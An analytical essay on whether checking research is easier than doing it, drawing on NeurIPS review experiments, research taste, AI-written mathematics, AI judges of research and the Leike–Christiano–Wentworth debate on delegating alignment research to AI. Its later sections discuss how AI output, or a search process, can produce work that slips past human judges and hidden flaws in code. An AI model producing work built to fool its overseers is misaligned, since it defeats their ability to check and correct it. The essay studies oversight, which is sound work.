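In 2022, Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, used the 2021 experiment to argue in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating research is easier than producing it. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time. He called this an incredibly high rate for so little effort, and noted that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 70–80% of the time when judging the output of language models.

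The NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, but chance alone would give about 65% at that acceptance rate. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.35. Labellers who agree 75% of the time when choosing the better of two answers have a higher kappa, 0.5, because chance would give them only 50%.

The 94% is more misleading. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few as spotlights or, more rarely, as talks, called orals. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the conference had accepted only the orals and spotlights. One committee would have accepted 29 of the 882 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. They would have disagreed about 48 papers, or 5.4% (the paper's text says 5.8%), and agreed about the other 94–95%. Of the 834 papers they agreed on, 831 were ones that neither would have accepted. Two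 committees that each picked 3% of the papers at random would also agree on about 94% of them.

In the chairs' results, when one committee rated a paper as an oral or spotlight, the other accepted it, even as a poster, in only 28 of 54 cases, or 52%. A reader of Leike's sentence would probably take that figure to be 94%. For papers that the first committee accepted as posters, the other committee's acceptance rate was 49%. The chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, had already pointed out in an earlier blog post, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, that more than half of the spotlights chosen by either committee were rejected by the other. The other committee accepted all six orals as posters, but six papers are too few to conclude much from.

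The part of Leike's argument that still stands is that 12 hours of reviewing produces a kappa of about a third. If the 2021 committees had chosen papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them, give or take three percentage points. They disagreed on only 23%, which luck can't explain, so something about the papers influenced both committees.

Reviewing also takes little enough time that a conference could get many more reviews of each paper. In the 2014 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55. If reviewers judge independently and each committee had three, averaging 30 reviewers per committee would raise the correlation to about 0.9. That would take each committee 90 hours per paper, which is still less than a tenth of the time spent writing it. This is probably the strongest argument for Leike's view, but averaging reduces only the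 errors that differ from one reviewer to the next.

Giving reviewers more time might not help as much as adding more reviewers. In 2021, the chairs also asked authors to rank their own submissions. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which of two was better around a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed. Lack of reading time is unlikely to explain this, since they had worked on the papers for months. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what each person values in research.

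Leike claimed only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He said the evidence doesn't imply the same for alignment research, though he thought it pointed strongly that way. He also wrote that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. If so, reviewers probably agree less on conceptual alignment research than they do at NeurIPS, where many papers report experiments on standard benchmarks.

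### Why agreement is not correctness

If every paper has one correct verdict, one committee is wrong whenever two disagree. In the round-figure conference, the committees disagree about 200 papers, so at least 200 of their 1,600 verdicts (12.5%) are wrong. The number could be much higher, because the committees could both be wrong about any of the 600 papers on which they agree.

Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that agree perfectly because both accept papers based on their number of references. They add that if some errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better, because consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every time. If only half of all committees would reject an unusual paper, it will get in somewhere after a few attempts.

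Committees can also miss errors. Some of the 2021 disagreements arose because one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work, and the other had not. If each committee misses some problems, both will sometimes miss the same one, and the experiment then records an agreement. In the imagined deception paper, for example, both might accept a benchmark that measures role-play. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

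The amount of judgement that reviewers share is hard to estimate. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Personal opinion therefore accounted for about half of the variation in scores that remained after removing harshness.

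That estimate looks too high. If half of the variation were shared, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have a correlation of 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3), or about 0.75. The observed correlation of 0.55 is what we would expect if only about 30% were shared. Cortes and Lawrence compare 0.55 with the model's figure of 0.50, but 0.50 is the correlation between two individual reviewers. Discussion could explain the gap, because reviewers on the same committee influence each other and the model would then count some of their common opinion as the paper's quality. The NIH panels showed the same pattern more strongly.

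### Review scores and later citations

In 2021, seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. Citations are a flawed standard, but the reviewers had no control over them. Cortes and Lawrence used the logarithm of citations so that a few very famous papers wouldn't dominate the result.

Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Reviewers did slightly better when asked directly whether a paper could have a major impact (0.16). The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also find easier to use and cite.

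They then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, many of them in other good venues. For these papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.22, weak but clearly above zero. They concluded that the 2014 process identified poor papers well but often failed to recognize good ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Is bad work easier to spot than good work?

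Reviewers are plausibly better at spotting bad work than good work. Other results seem to support this, but some are weaker evidence than they appear. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest, regardless of expertise.

Rates like these would differ even if reviewers were equally good at spotting good and bad work, because most applications are rejected. In the round-figure conference, the second committee also rejects 500 of the 600 papers that the first rejects, or 83%, but accepts only half of those that the first accepts. By chance, those rates would be 75% and 25%, so both are a third of the way from chance to full agreement. With only two possible verdicts and equal acceptance rates, correcting for chance in this way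 always gives the same result for rejections and acceptances, so accept-or-reject decisions can't show that reviewers are better at spotting bad work than good work.

Moving the line is more informative. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' markings to work out how much better than luck the committees would have done at different acceptance rates:

| Papers accepted | Improvement over luck |
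|---|---|
| 3.1% (orals and spotlights only) | 8% |
| 16.0% | 25% |
| 22.7% (the actual decisions) | 35% |
| 34.4% | 35% |

Committees were therefore much worse at identifying the very best papers than at separating roughly the top third from the rest. Some of that drop would happen with any noisy score, because few papers are at the extreme and small errors move them across the cutoff. The choice of orals and spotlights also depended on factors other than quality, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience. The chairs concluded that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

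The difference in how well scores predict citations also has a partly statistical explanation. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation. If scores followed a bell curve and predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would fall to about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation of 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, which is modest evidence that reviewers really are worse at ranking good papers. Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find 584 of the rejected papers, which adds some doubt because many of those probably never attracted a reader.

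The results suggest that reviewers can screen out weak work moderately well but have little ability to rank strong work. Reviewers can partly succeed at discarding the worst third of a research programme's proposals, but if they picked the best of a hundred good ones, another panel would probably choose differently.

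## How much of research quality is a matter of taste?

People use "a difference of taste" to describe two kinds of disagreement. Two panels may pick different winners from the same hundred good proposals because they disagree about which will succeed, and later results may show which panel was right. They may also expect the same results from every proposal but want different things from research.

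Taste as a skill is the ability to predict which questions, methods and results will prove fruitful. A supervisor who has watched forty projects fail may sense that a student's idea will fail too, without being able to explain why. If she wrote down her hunches, someone could later count how many were right, though it might take decades to find out.

Taste in the sense of preference is how much a person cares about one good quality compared with another. Suppose two judges agree that the deception paper's experiments are careful, its idea is old, and developers could use its method tomorrow, but one calls the paper excellent and the other calls it dull. Waiting ten years wouldn't show who was right, because they never disagreed about what would happen.

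A reviewer who writes "not very exciting" could be exercising a skill or expressing a preference. The difference matters a lot for anyone who hopes to train an AI system to judge research, because a judgment based on skill can eventually be checked against an answer key, while a preference may have none.

### Kuhn's argument about shared criteria

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn asked how scientists choose between rival theories. He listed five qualities that they all look for:

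- accuracy, meaning agreement with observation
- consistency, both internal and with other accepted theories
- scope, meaning that the theory explains more than its author designed it to explain
- simplicity
- fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings

Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria, but that the criteria don't determine a single choice. Each one is imprecise, so two people can apply it differently to the same theory. The criteria also conflict, and the list doesn't include a weight for each.

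Thomas Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centred one. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, which explained why stones fall by placing the Earth at the centre. Which system was simpler depended on how simplicity was measured. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either, but Copernicus could explain the broad pattern of its motion with one circle where Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer in 1550 could therefore have applied all five of Kuhn's criteria carefully and chosen either system.

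The podcaster Patel discusses the same story in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician. He thinks Copernicus's idea survived its early failures through judgement that nobody can articulate, let alone turn into a training signal for AI.

Kuhn's point about weights doesn't depend on vagueness. Suppose two judges score three papers out of 10 for rigour, novelty and usefulness, and agree on all nine scores. Judge 1 gives rigour 60% of the weight and the other two criteria 20% each. Judge 2 gives novelty 60% and the other two 20% each.

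| | Rigour | Novelty | Usefulness | Judge 1's total | Judge 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Paper B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Paper C | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Judge 1 ranks the papers A, C, B, and Judge 2 ranks them B, C, A. A third judge who gave usefulness 60% of the weight would rank C first, so any of the three papers can win. More reading time or better training in spotting errors would not settle the disagreement, because the judges already agree about everything in the papers.

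A fourth paper that scored 3, 2 and 4 would come last for all of them, whatever their weights, because it scores lower than the others on every criterion. This may be part of why reviewers are better at screening out weak work than at ranking strong work.

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to a matter of taste. He replied that if a man says he enjoyed a film, his friend can't sensibly tell him he is mistaken, but if he calls it a potboiler, the two can give reasons and change their minds. Kuhn thought choosing a theory was like making the second remark. He also thought it useful that scientists weigh the criteria for a theory differently. If they all followed the same rule, they would all take up a new theory at once or all ignore it, and most new theories turn out to be wrong. Because they differ, a few can develop an idea while the rest wait.

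Judges who share an aim can also be wrong about how much weight to give each quality of a paper. If two judges weight rigour differently but both want only to reduce how often deployed models deceive people in five years' time, the best weight is whichever one picks out the papers that bring this about. At least one of the judges is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which. The more specific a field's common goal is, therefore, the less of research quality is preference. Alignment researchers have a more specific goal than most scientists, but the dispute over RLHF showed that they can share the goal of safe AI and still disagree about whether making chatbots behave serves it.

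### How reviewers weigh criteria

Peer review forms often ask for a score on each criterion and an overall recommendation, so researchers can study how reviewers turn the scores into a recommendation. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2021) did this in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, using about 9,000 reviews of more than 2,000 papers submitted to IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. Reviewers had scored each paper on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality.

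The three researchers assumed that each reviewer has a private way of converting those scores into a recommendation, and looked for the single conversion closest to everyone's. They measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences between the recommendations it gave and the reviewers' actual ones. They chose this measure because it was the only one in a broad family that met three conditions of fairness and good sense, including that no reviewer could pull the result towards her own view by lying about it.

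In the common conversion from scores on each criterion to an overall recommendation, technical quality and significance had a strong, roughly proportional influence. Writing and relevance mattered mainly at the extremes, so terrible writing sank a paper but decent writing was worth little more than mediocre writing. If the conference had used this conversion to choose papers, about 79% of its selections would have been the same.

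Private weights probably don't explain all of that difference, because committees also discuss papers and notice things that no criterion covers. Applying one set of weights to every paper would make decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't make the weights correct. It would replace each reviewer's preference with something like the community's average preference, which a conference can reasonably want.

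### The penalty for novelty

Reviewers say they value novelty, and many review forms ask about it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers treat it in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They used 150 proposals for research on a disease, submitted at the invitation of a leading US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 scores, and hid the names of applicants and reviewers from each other. To measure novelty, they counted the pairs of subject keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in earlier medical literature.

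Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own specialty. The finding about specialty is firmer because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, which let the team compare the scores that near and distant experts gave the same proposal. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the very novel proposals may have been weaker in some way that the keywords didn't capture.

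We can only tell whether novel work deserves lower marks by looking at what becomes of it. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) examined the more than 600,000 research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher when the journals came from distant fields. About 11% of the papers were novel by this measure, and the researchers called the most novel 1% "highly novel".

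Over the long run, highly novel papers had roughly 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field than papers with no new combination of cited journals. But their results varied more, and the papers were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years. They also tended to appear in journals with lower average citation rates than expected. A reference list is a crude measure of novelty, since an author can have a new idea while citing the usual journals. Still, the pattern suggests that editors and early readers underrate some of this work.

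Part of the penalty could therefore be a failure of skill, if reviewers wrongly predict that an unfamiliar idea will fail. Another part could be a preference about risk. If one project is certain to produce 10 units of value, and another has a 10% chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing, they are worth the same on average. Two reviewers could accept both forecasts and still choose differently. A charity that can afford only one grant might sensibly take the safe project, while an agency that makes 500 grants has much less reason to avoid the gamble.

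### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics ought to leave less room for taste than any other subject, because a proof either works or doesn't, and computers can now check many proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, by an unreleased AI model that it had set to work on about 4,000 problems. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300, or about 42%, have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

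If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. Human referees have not always been able to establish this. The mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and a large amount of computer calculation. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof. Hales then turned to a formal proof, which took about 20 person-years to write.

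A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Lean's main library defines one divided by zero as zero for convenience, so "1 ÷ 0 = 0" is a theorem in it, which would mislead a reader who didn't know the convention. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They saw little room for a mismatch in one of the most important results, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition.

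The formal proof may also differ from the one in the paper. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says that its models may have found two proofs. So the Lean proof supports the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to build on the paper's argument still has to check it by hand.

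No formal check can determine which results matter. One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the interesting zeros on the centre line of a certain strip. The new paper rules them out of the outer eighth on each side, whereas earlier results excluded only a sliver that narrows higher up the strip. Leech and colleagues graded the paper's significance, originality and practical use separately. They called its significance unprecedented if the result holds, and noted that other papers already build on it. They quoted a verdict of "nothing much", with a question mark, for originality, because the proof largely makes two existing methods work together, and wrote "none" for practical use.

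Those grades are a real example of what the table above shows. A mathematician who cares most about how strong a theorem is would rank this one near the top, and Alex Kontorovich said that a human author would without question have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A mathematician who looks for new ideas might rank it lower. Other reactions that the blogger thezvi (2026) collected in *New Math from OpenAI* also followed people's interests. Steven Strogatz singled out a faster method of multiplying large tables of numbers, although nobody has yet found a case where it saves time in practice. Isaac Kim chose five results from quantum physics and computing, fields he called "dear to my heart".

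Whole disciplines can differ in the same way. In late October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. As the Hindustan Times explains, many physicists consider the question unimportant because the theory's predictions already match their measurements. For mathematicians it is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The two groups agree on what the theorem means and how accurate the theory's predictions are, but mathematicians give more weight to rigour.

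Opinions also differed on whether the purpose of mathematics is to solve problems. At Caltech on 9 October, Terence Tao compared open problems to lighthouses that help people explore, and argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution. He called further blind optimisation of problem-solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians before the October release for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Interviewees similarly argued that mathematics has many goals and that only some involve open problems.

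Tao predicts that mathematicians who are handed solutions will develop fewer new ideas, and the next few decades could prove him wrong. He also prefers mathematics that people understand, and that preference can't be proved wrong in the same way. The prediction and the preference support each other in his argument, but a critic could accept one and reject the other. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, by contrast, thought that the release began a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He was complaining about the writing, which can be bad even when the proof is correct.

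Judgements of importance also shaped the release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Leech and colleagues note that 90 of the apparent proofs address problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics, but that AI systems drew up the list. The count's usefulness depends on how well those systems judged which problems matter.

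### Training AI systems to recognise good research

Several groups have tried to measure research taste in AI systems or train it into them. Each needed a number or label to stand for good research, and these signals differ in how closely they match either kind of taste.

The signal closest to taste as a skill is whether an idea worked, and two of the groups used it.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can predict from written descriptions which of two ideas will score better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers collected pairs of competing ideas and their results from conference papers, trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, and let it search the literature. On language-processing ideas, the model chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while human experts did so 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The model's accuracy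 was 77% on the whole test set and 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

The experts' score gives some reason, though a limited one, to doubt taste as a skill. Both ideas in a pair had usually been good enough to publish, so the experts faced the same problem as reviewers ranking strong work. The signal records what happened, so it is a true answer key to a narrow question, but it doesn't show whether the benchmarks measure anything worth improving.

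*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used the same kind of signal with much smaller models. A model got no credit for a pair if its answers were inconsistent, so random guessing would score 25%. Two untrained models scored 25.3% and 30.0%. Training raised the scores, and most of the trained models did better on pairs whose results differed more.

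Citations give a broader signal that is further from quality. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model to predict a paper's citations after five years from its title, abstract and date alone. For papers from 2021, the rank correlation between predicted and actual citations was 0.62. The NeurIPS reviewers' scores did far worse, but the comparison is unfair because the reviewers were judging quality within one conference, while the model could predict much better by favoring topics that attract many authors. A model can forecast attention well this way without being able to tell a sound paper from a flawed one on the same topic.

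Li and Jacobson also used the model to steer a system that proposes research ideas. Another language model judged the steered ideas more impactful than unsteered ones 57% of the time. That is a small advantage, and nobody had tested the judging model's own taste. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that even the leading models fail to judge novelty reliably.

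In *ARAC*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) draw on both conference acceptance and expert opinion. They took 7,000 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences and built a library of the points reviewers raised in the review discussions. To grade an AI system's research proposal, their software finds the five most relevant points and awards up to three marks for how well the proposal handles each. The scores correlated at 0.81 with rankings by PhD candidates.

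This is good evidence that the marking scheme captures what those PhD candidates value, but weak evidence that the proposals would lead anywhere, because the scheme and the candidates both reflect the field's current opinion. Some marks also depend directly on matching the published paper's references, so a system that found better ones would lose marks. Cui and colleagues report that their library, built from papers of 2025 and 2026, improved scoring on a set of reviews from 2025 but gave unsatisfactory results on a set from 2024, so they plan to update it regularly. Standards of good evidence probably changed little in a year, so I suspect that much of the library reflects which topics and objections reviewers currently care about.

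## Is checking work easier than doing it, as a general rule?

A judge who makes mistakes can still be worth having if judging takes far less effort than doing the work, for example if a team can assess a hundred proposals in the time it takes to carry out one. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* is based on the idea that evaluation is easier than generation, which he calls a "very general principle". Christiano broadly agrees. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks they are badly wrong, and the three have argued about it in essays and forum comments.

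### Problems that are quick to check

The strongest support for the principle comes from theoretical computer science. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes a university with 400 students and 100 dormitory places, where the dean has listed pairs of students who must not both get a place. If a colleague proposes 100 names, a computer can check all 4,950 pairs against the dean's list in a moment. Finding 100 names with no forbidden pair can be infeasible, because there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to pick 100 students out of 400, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every list.

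The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For a problem of size 300, squaring the size gives 90,000 steps. A search that doubles with every added item would need 2³⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, according to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*.

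Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can solve the problem and compare the answers. For example, you can check that 27 × 89 = 2,403 by multiplying. Nobody has proved that NP contains any problems outside P, but most experts believe it does, partly because thousands of NP problems have resisted every attempt to find a fast method. If they are right, no fast method exists for solving those problems, even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

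This supports Leike only for problems that have a quick check, and whether research is like that is in dispute. It also concerns methods that must work on every case, so we can infer little from it about how hard a typical case is. The quick check also only confirms that a solution exists. A colleague who has found 100 compatible students can prove it by handing over the names, but one who reports that no such group exists has, as far as anyone knows, no equally short proof. Saying that a research proposal has no serious flaw is also a claim that something doesn't exist.

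### Games, phones and quantum computers

Leike also gives examples from everyday life. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and he argues that this must be true of any game worth watching, because otherwise nobody could follow it. Buyers can compare two phones, including their battery life and how nice they are to hold, without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time judging their staff than the staff spend working. If they couldn't judge staff in that time, Leike argues, promotions and firings would be close to random, and firms that skipped performance reviews would outperform those that held them. His last example is academic research, where he relies on the agreement between NeurIPS reviewers.

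When another forum user asked Christiano for examples from different fields, he drew them from research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. It is far easier for physicists to see that general relativity explains their observations than it would have been to invent the theory. Testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. Christiano attached conditions to some of his examples. A judge of software needs to use the program, read a clear explanation of it and have good tests. A judge of machine-learning research usually needs more than the paper, such as the code or an independent replication. Christiano thought that checking was also easier in philosophy, forecasting and ideas about alignment, but admitted that the evidence was less objective.

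These cases are good evidence that checking is often easier than doing, but weaker evidence about research without an answer key. In most of them, something other than the judge's opinion settles the matter, such as a scoreboard, a working machine or an astronomical observation. Leike's own exceptions show what happens without such a test. People who buy nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without laboratory equipment, and poor products often flood the market. Writing one's signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Leike leaves open whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it when nobody may run the code.

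He adds an argument that doesn't depend on examples. If evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find its own solution. Human research would then face the same problem as research by AI. One commenter on a related post by Leike worried instead that people are too easily convinced, because informal arguments can look good but contain hidden flaws.

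The commenter's example was cryptography, and Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one. The commenter then asked him to count the decades cryptographers had spent working out which attacks a cipher has to withstand as part of the work of checking. Inventing AES, a cipher used all over the world, took perhaps a tenth of that effort, and nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. The tenth is a guess, but the point behind it is sound. A trained judge's quick verdict may rest on earlier work by other people, just as a quick check of Wei's 900-digit sum does.

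### A program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample also comes from computer science. A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do, but deciding whether somebody else's program halts can be very hard. For example, a program could work through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that since 1742.

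Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide the question for all programs. Hehner (2015), in *the Halting Collection*, states the task in modern terms as writing a program that reads the text of any program and an input, and reports whether the program would ever stop on that input. The proof that this is impossible is short.

1. Suppose that somebody has written such a program, and call it H.
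2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D runs H to find out whether that program would halt when fed its own text. If the result is "halts", D runs for ever. If the result is "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Feed D its own text. If H reports that D halts, D runs for ever, and if H reports that D runs for ever, D halts. H gives the wrong result either way, so H cannot exist.

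Generation is trivial in this task, but general verification is impossible. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is generally easier than solving because they learned it from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that can be checked quickly. Those problems only support the conclusion that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which he finds much less impressive. He suspects everyday examples have the same bias, since people tend to delegate or pay for jobs whose results they can judge.

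That is a good reason not to generalise from a list of familiar cases. But the restricted rule is still informative, because some easily checked problems, like 27 × 89, are just as easy to solve, and P ≠ NP would mean that many others are not. The halting example also compares unequal jobs. The writer picks one easy program, such as one that prints "hello", which is also trivial to check, while the checker has to handle every program that anyone might write.

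In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare two more closely matched jobs, finding true statements about what a program does and checking statements that someone else has proposed. They make precise the common belief that finding is harder. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem for both jobs. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to other questions about a program's behaviour. So the checker has the easier task but still can't do it for every program.

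### "Try again"

Christiano replied to the halting example with a simpler one. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. If somebody delivers a pile that is 6.0000001 inches tall, the judge needs very precise instruments and a philosophical account of "tall" to decide whether it counts. She can avoid this by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts and receives something like the Goldbach search can reject it and ask for another.

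This answers the example as Wentworth first gave it. A judge doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program halts if she accepts only programs she can see will halt. As a result, she rejects some good work, including true results with arguments too obscure to follow. The method also depends on her noticing when a case is unclear.

Wentworth's answer concerned the cases the judge doesn't notice. He wrote that checking gets hard when she has to cover every input or every way of failing, and harder still when something, not necessarily a person with bad intentions, is searching for work that will get past her. Asking for another try then also gives the search another chance to fool her. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one were punishable by death, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. Fraud investigators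 look efficient because nobody expects them to catch even most of the fraud.

Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper either if an error in it carried a death sentence. He accepted that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker needs only one weak point. But he thought the principle could help here if people applied it a second time, because even when a security hole is extremely hard to find, other people can usually confirm it easily once somebody claims to have found it. Leike makes the same point in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in code, but he finds it much easier to tell whether a language model is right when it points to a line and names an input that breaks it. AI systems could therefore look for flaws while people only judged the claims. Christiano said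 a really persuasive counterexample would be a program with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

The second use of the principle is the best argument on Christiano's side, but the dormitory example shows its limit. Someone who claims there is a hole at line 40 can hand over the proof, as with the list of 100 names, but someone who claims there are no holes has no such proof to offer, as with the report that no acceptable group exists. A critic can turn the search for flaws into a series of easy checks, but when the critic runs out of complaints, the judge knows only that this critic found nothing more. How strongly that suggests the work is sound depends on how good the critic is.

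Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect to notice flaws that people can't confirm, so never having seen one is very weak evidence that they are rare. He offered juries as indirect evidence that such flaws exist. A jury hears each lawyer attack the other side's case and is still notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Another commenter was unconvinced because juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as a lawyer never raising the decisive point.

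In his last message, Christiano listed ways to investigate the question. Researchers can search for flaws that take one hour to notice, then ten, then a hundred. They can test whether anyone can construct a flaw that is hard to confirm. They can also work in fields where the facts eventually settle the argument, as when someone proves a vulnerability by breaking in. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. The contestants hid flaws from human readers in short programs, so their entries are weaker evidence about flaws in something like a long argument about the behaviour of future AI systems.

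Another forum user raised an example from mathematics that partly supports both Wentworth and Christiano. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone and his readers were experts, so a flaw can escape willing judges for a long time, as Wentworth says. Once Heawood had described the gap, other mathematicians could confirm it, as Christiano would predict. But mathematicians agree on what counts as a gap in a proof, whereas critics of an argument about alignment may have to convince people who disagree about what counts as a flaw.

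### The client who can't tell

Wentworth took the argument beyond software in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth argues that such a client can't tell an expert from a confident bluffer, may misunderstand a real expert, and won't notice when the job has gone wrong. Failing to notice does the most damage, because trying again helps only someone who can see that the last attempt failed. Christiano's judge can send back work that looks doubtful, but an ignorant client will accept bad work that looks fine to him.

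He recommends that people who hope to hand alignment research to AI learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. He says people know little about aligning systems much smarter than themselves, so even a well-prepared client would be something of an amateur. A reviewer of the essay defends delegation because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, a correct solution to alignment would win over no more people than a wrong one. The reviewer still wants the client to move in small steps and think for a long time about each proposal.

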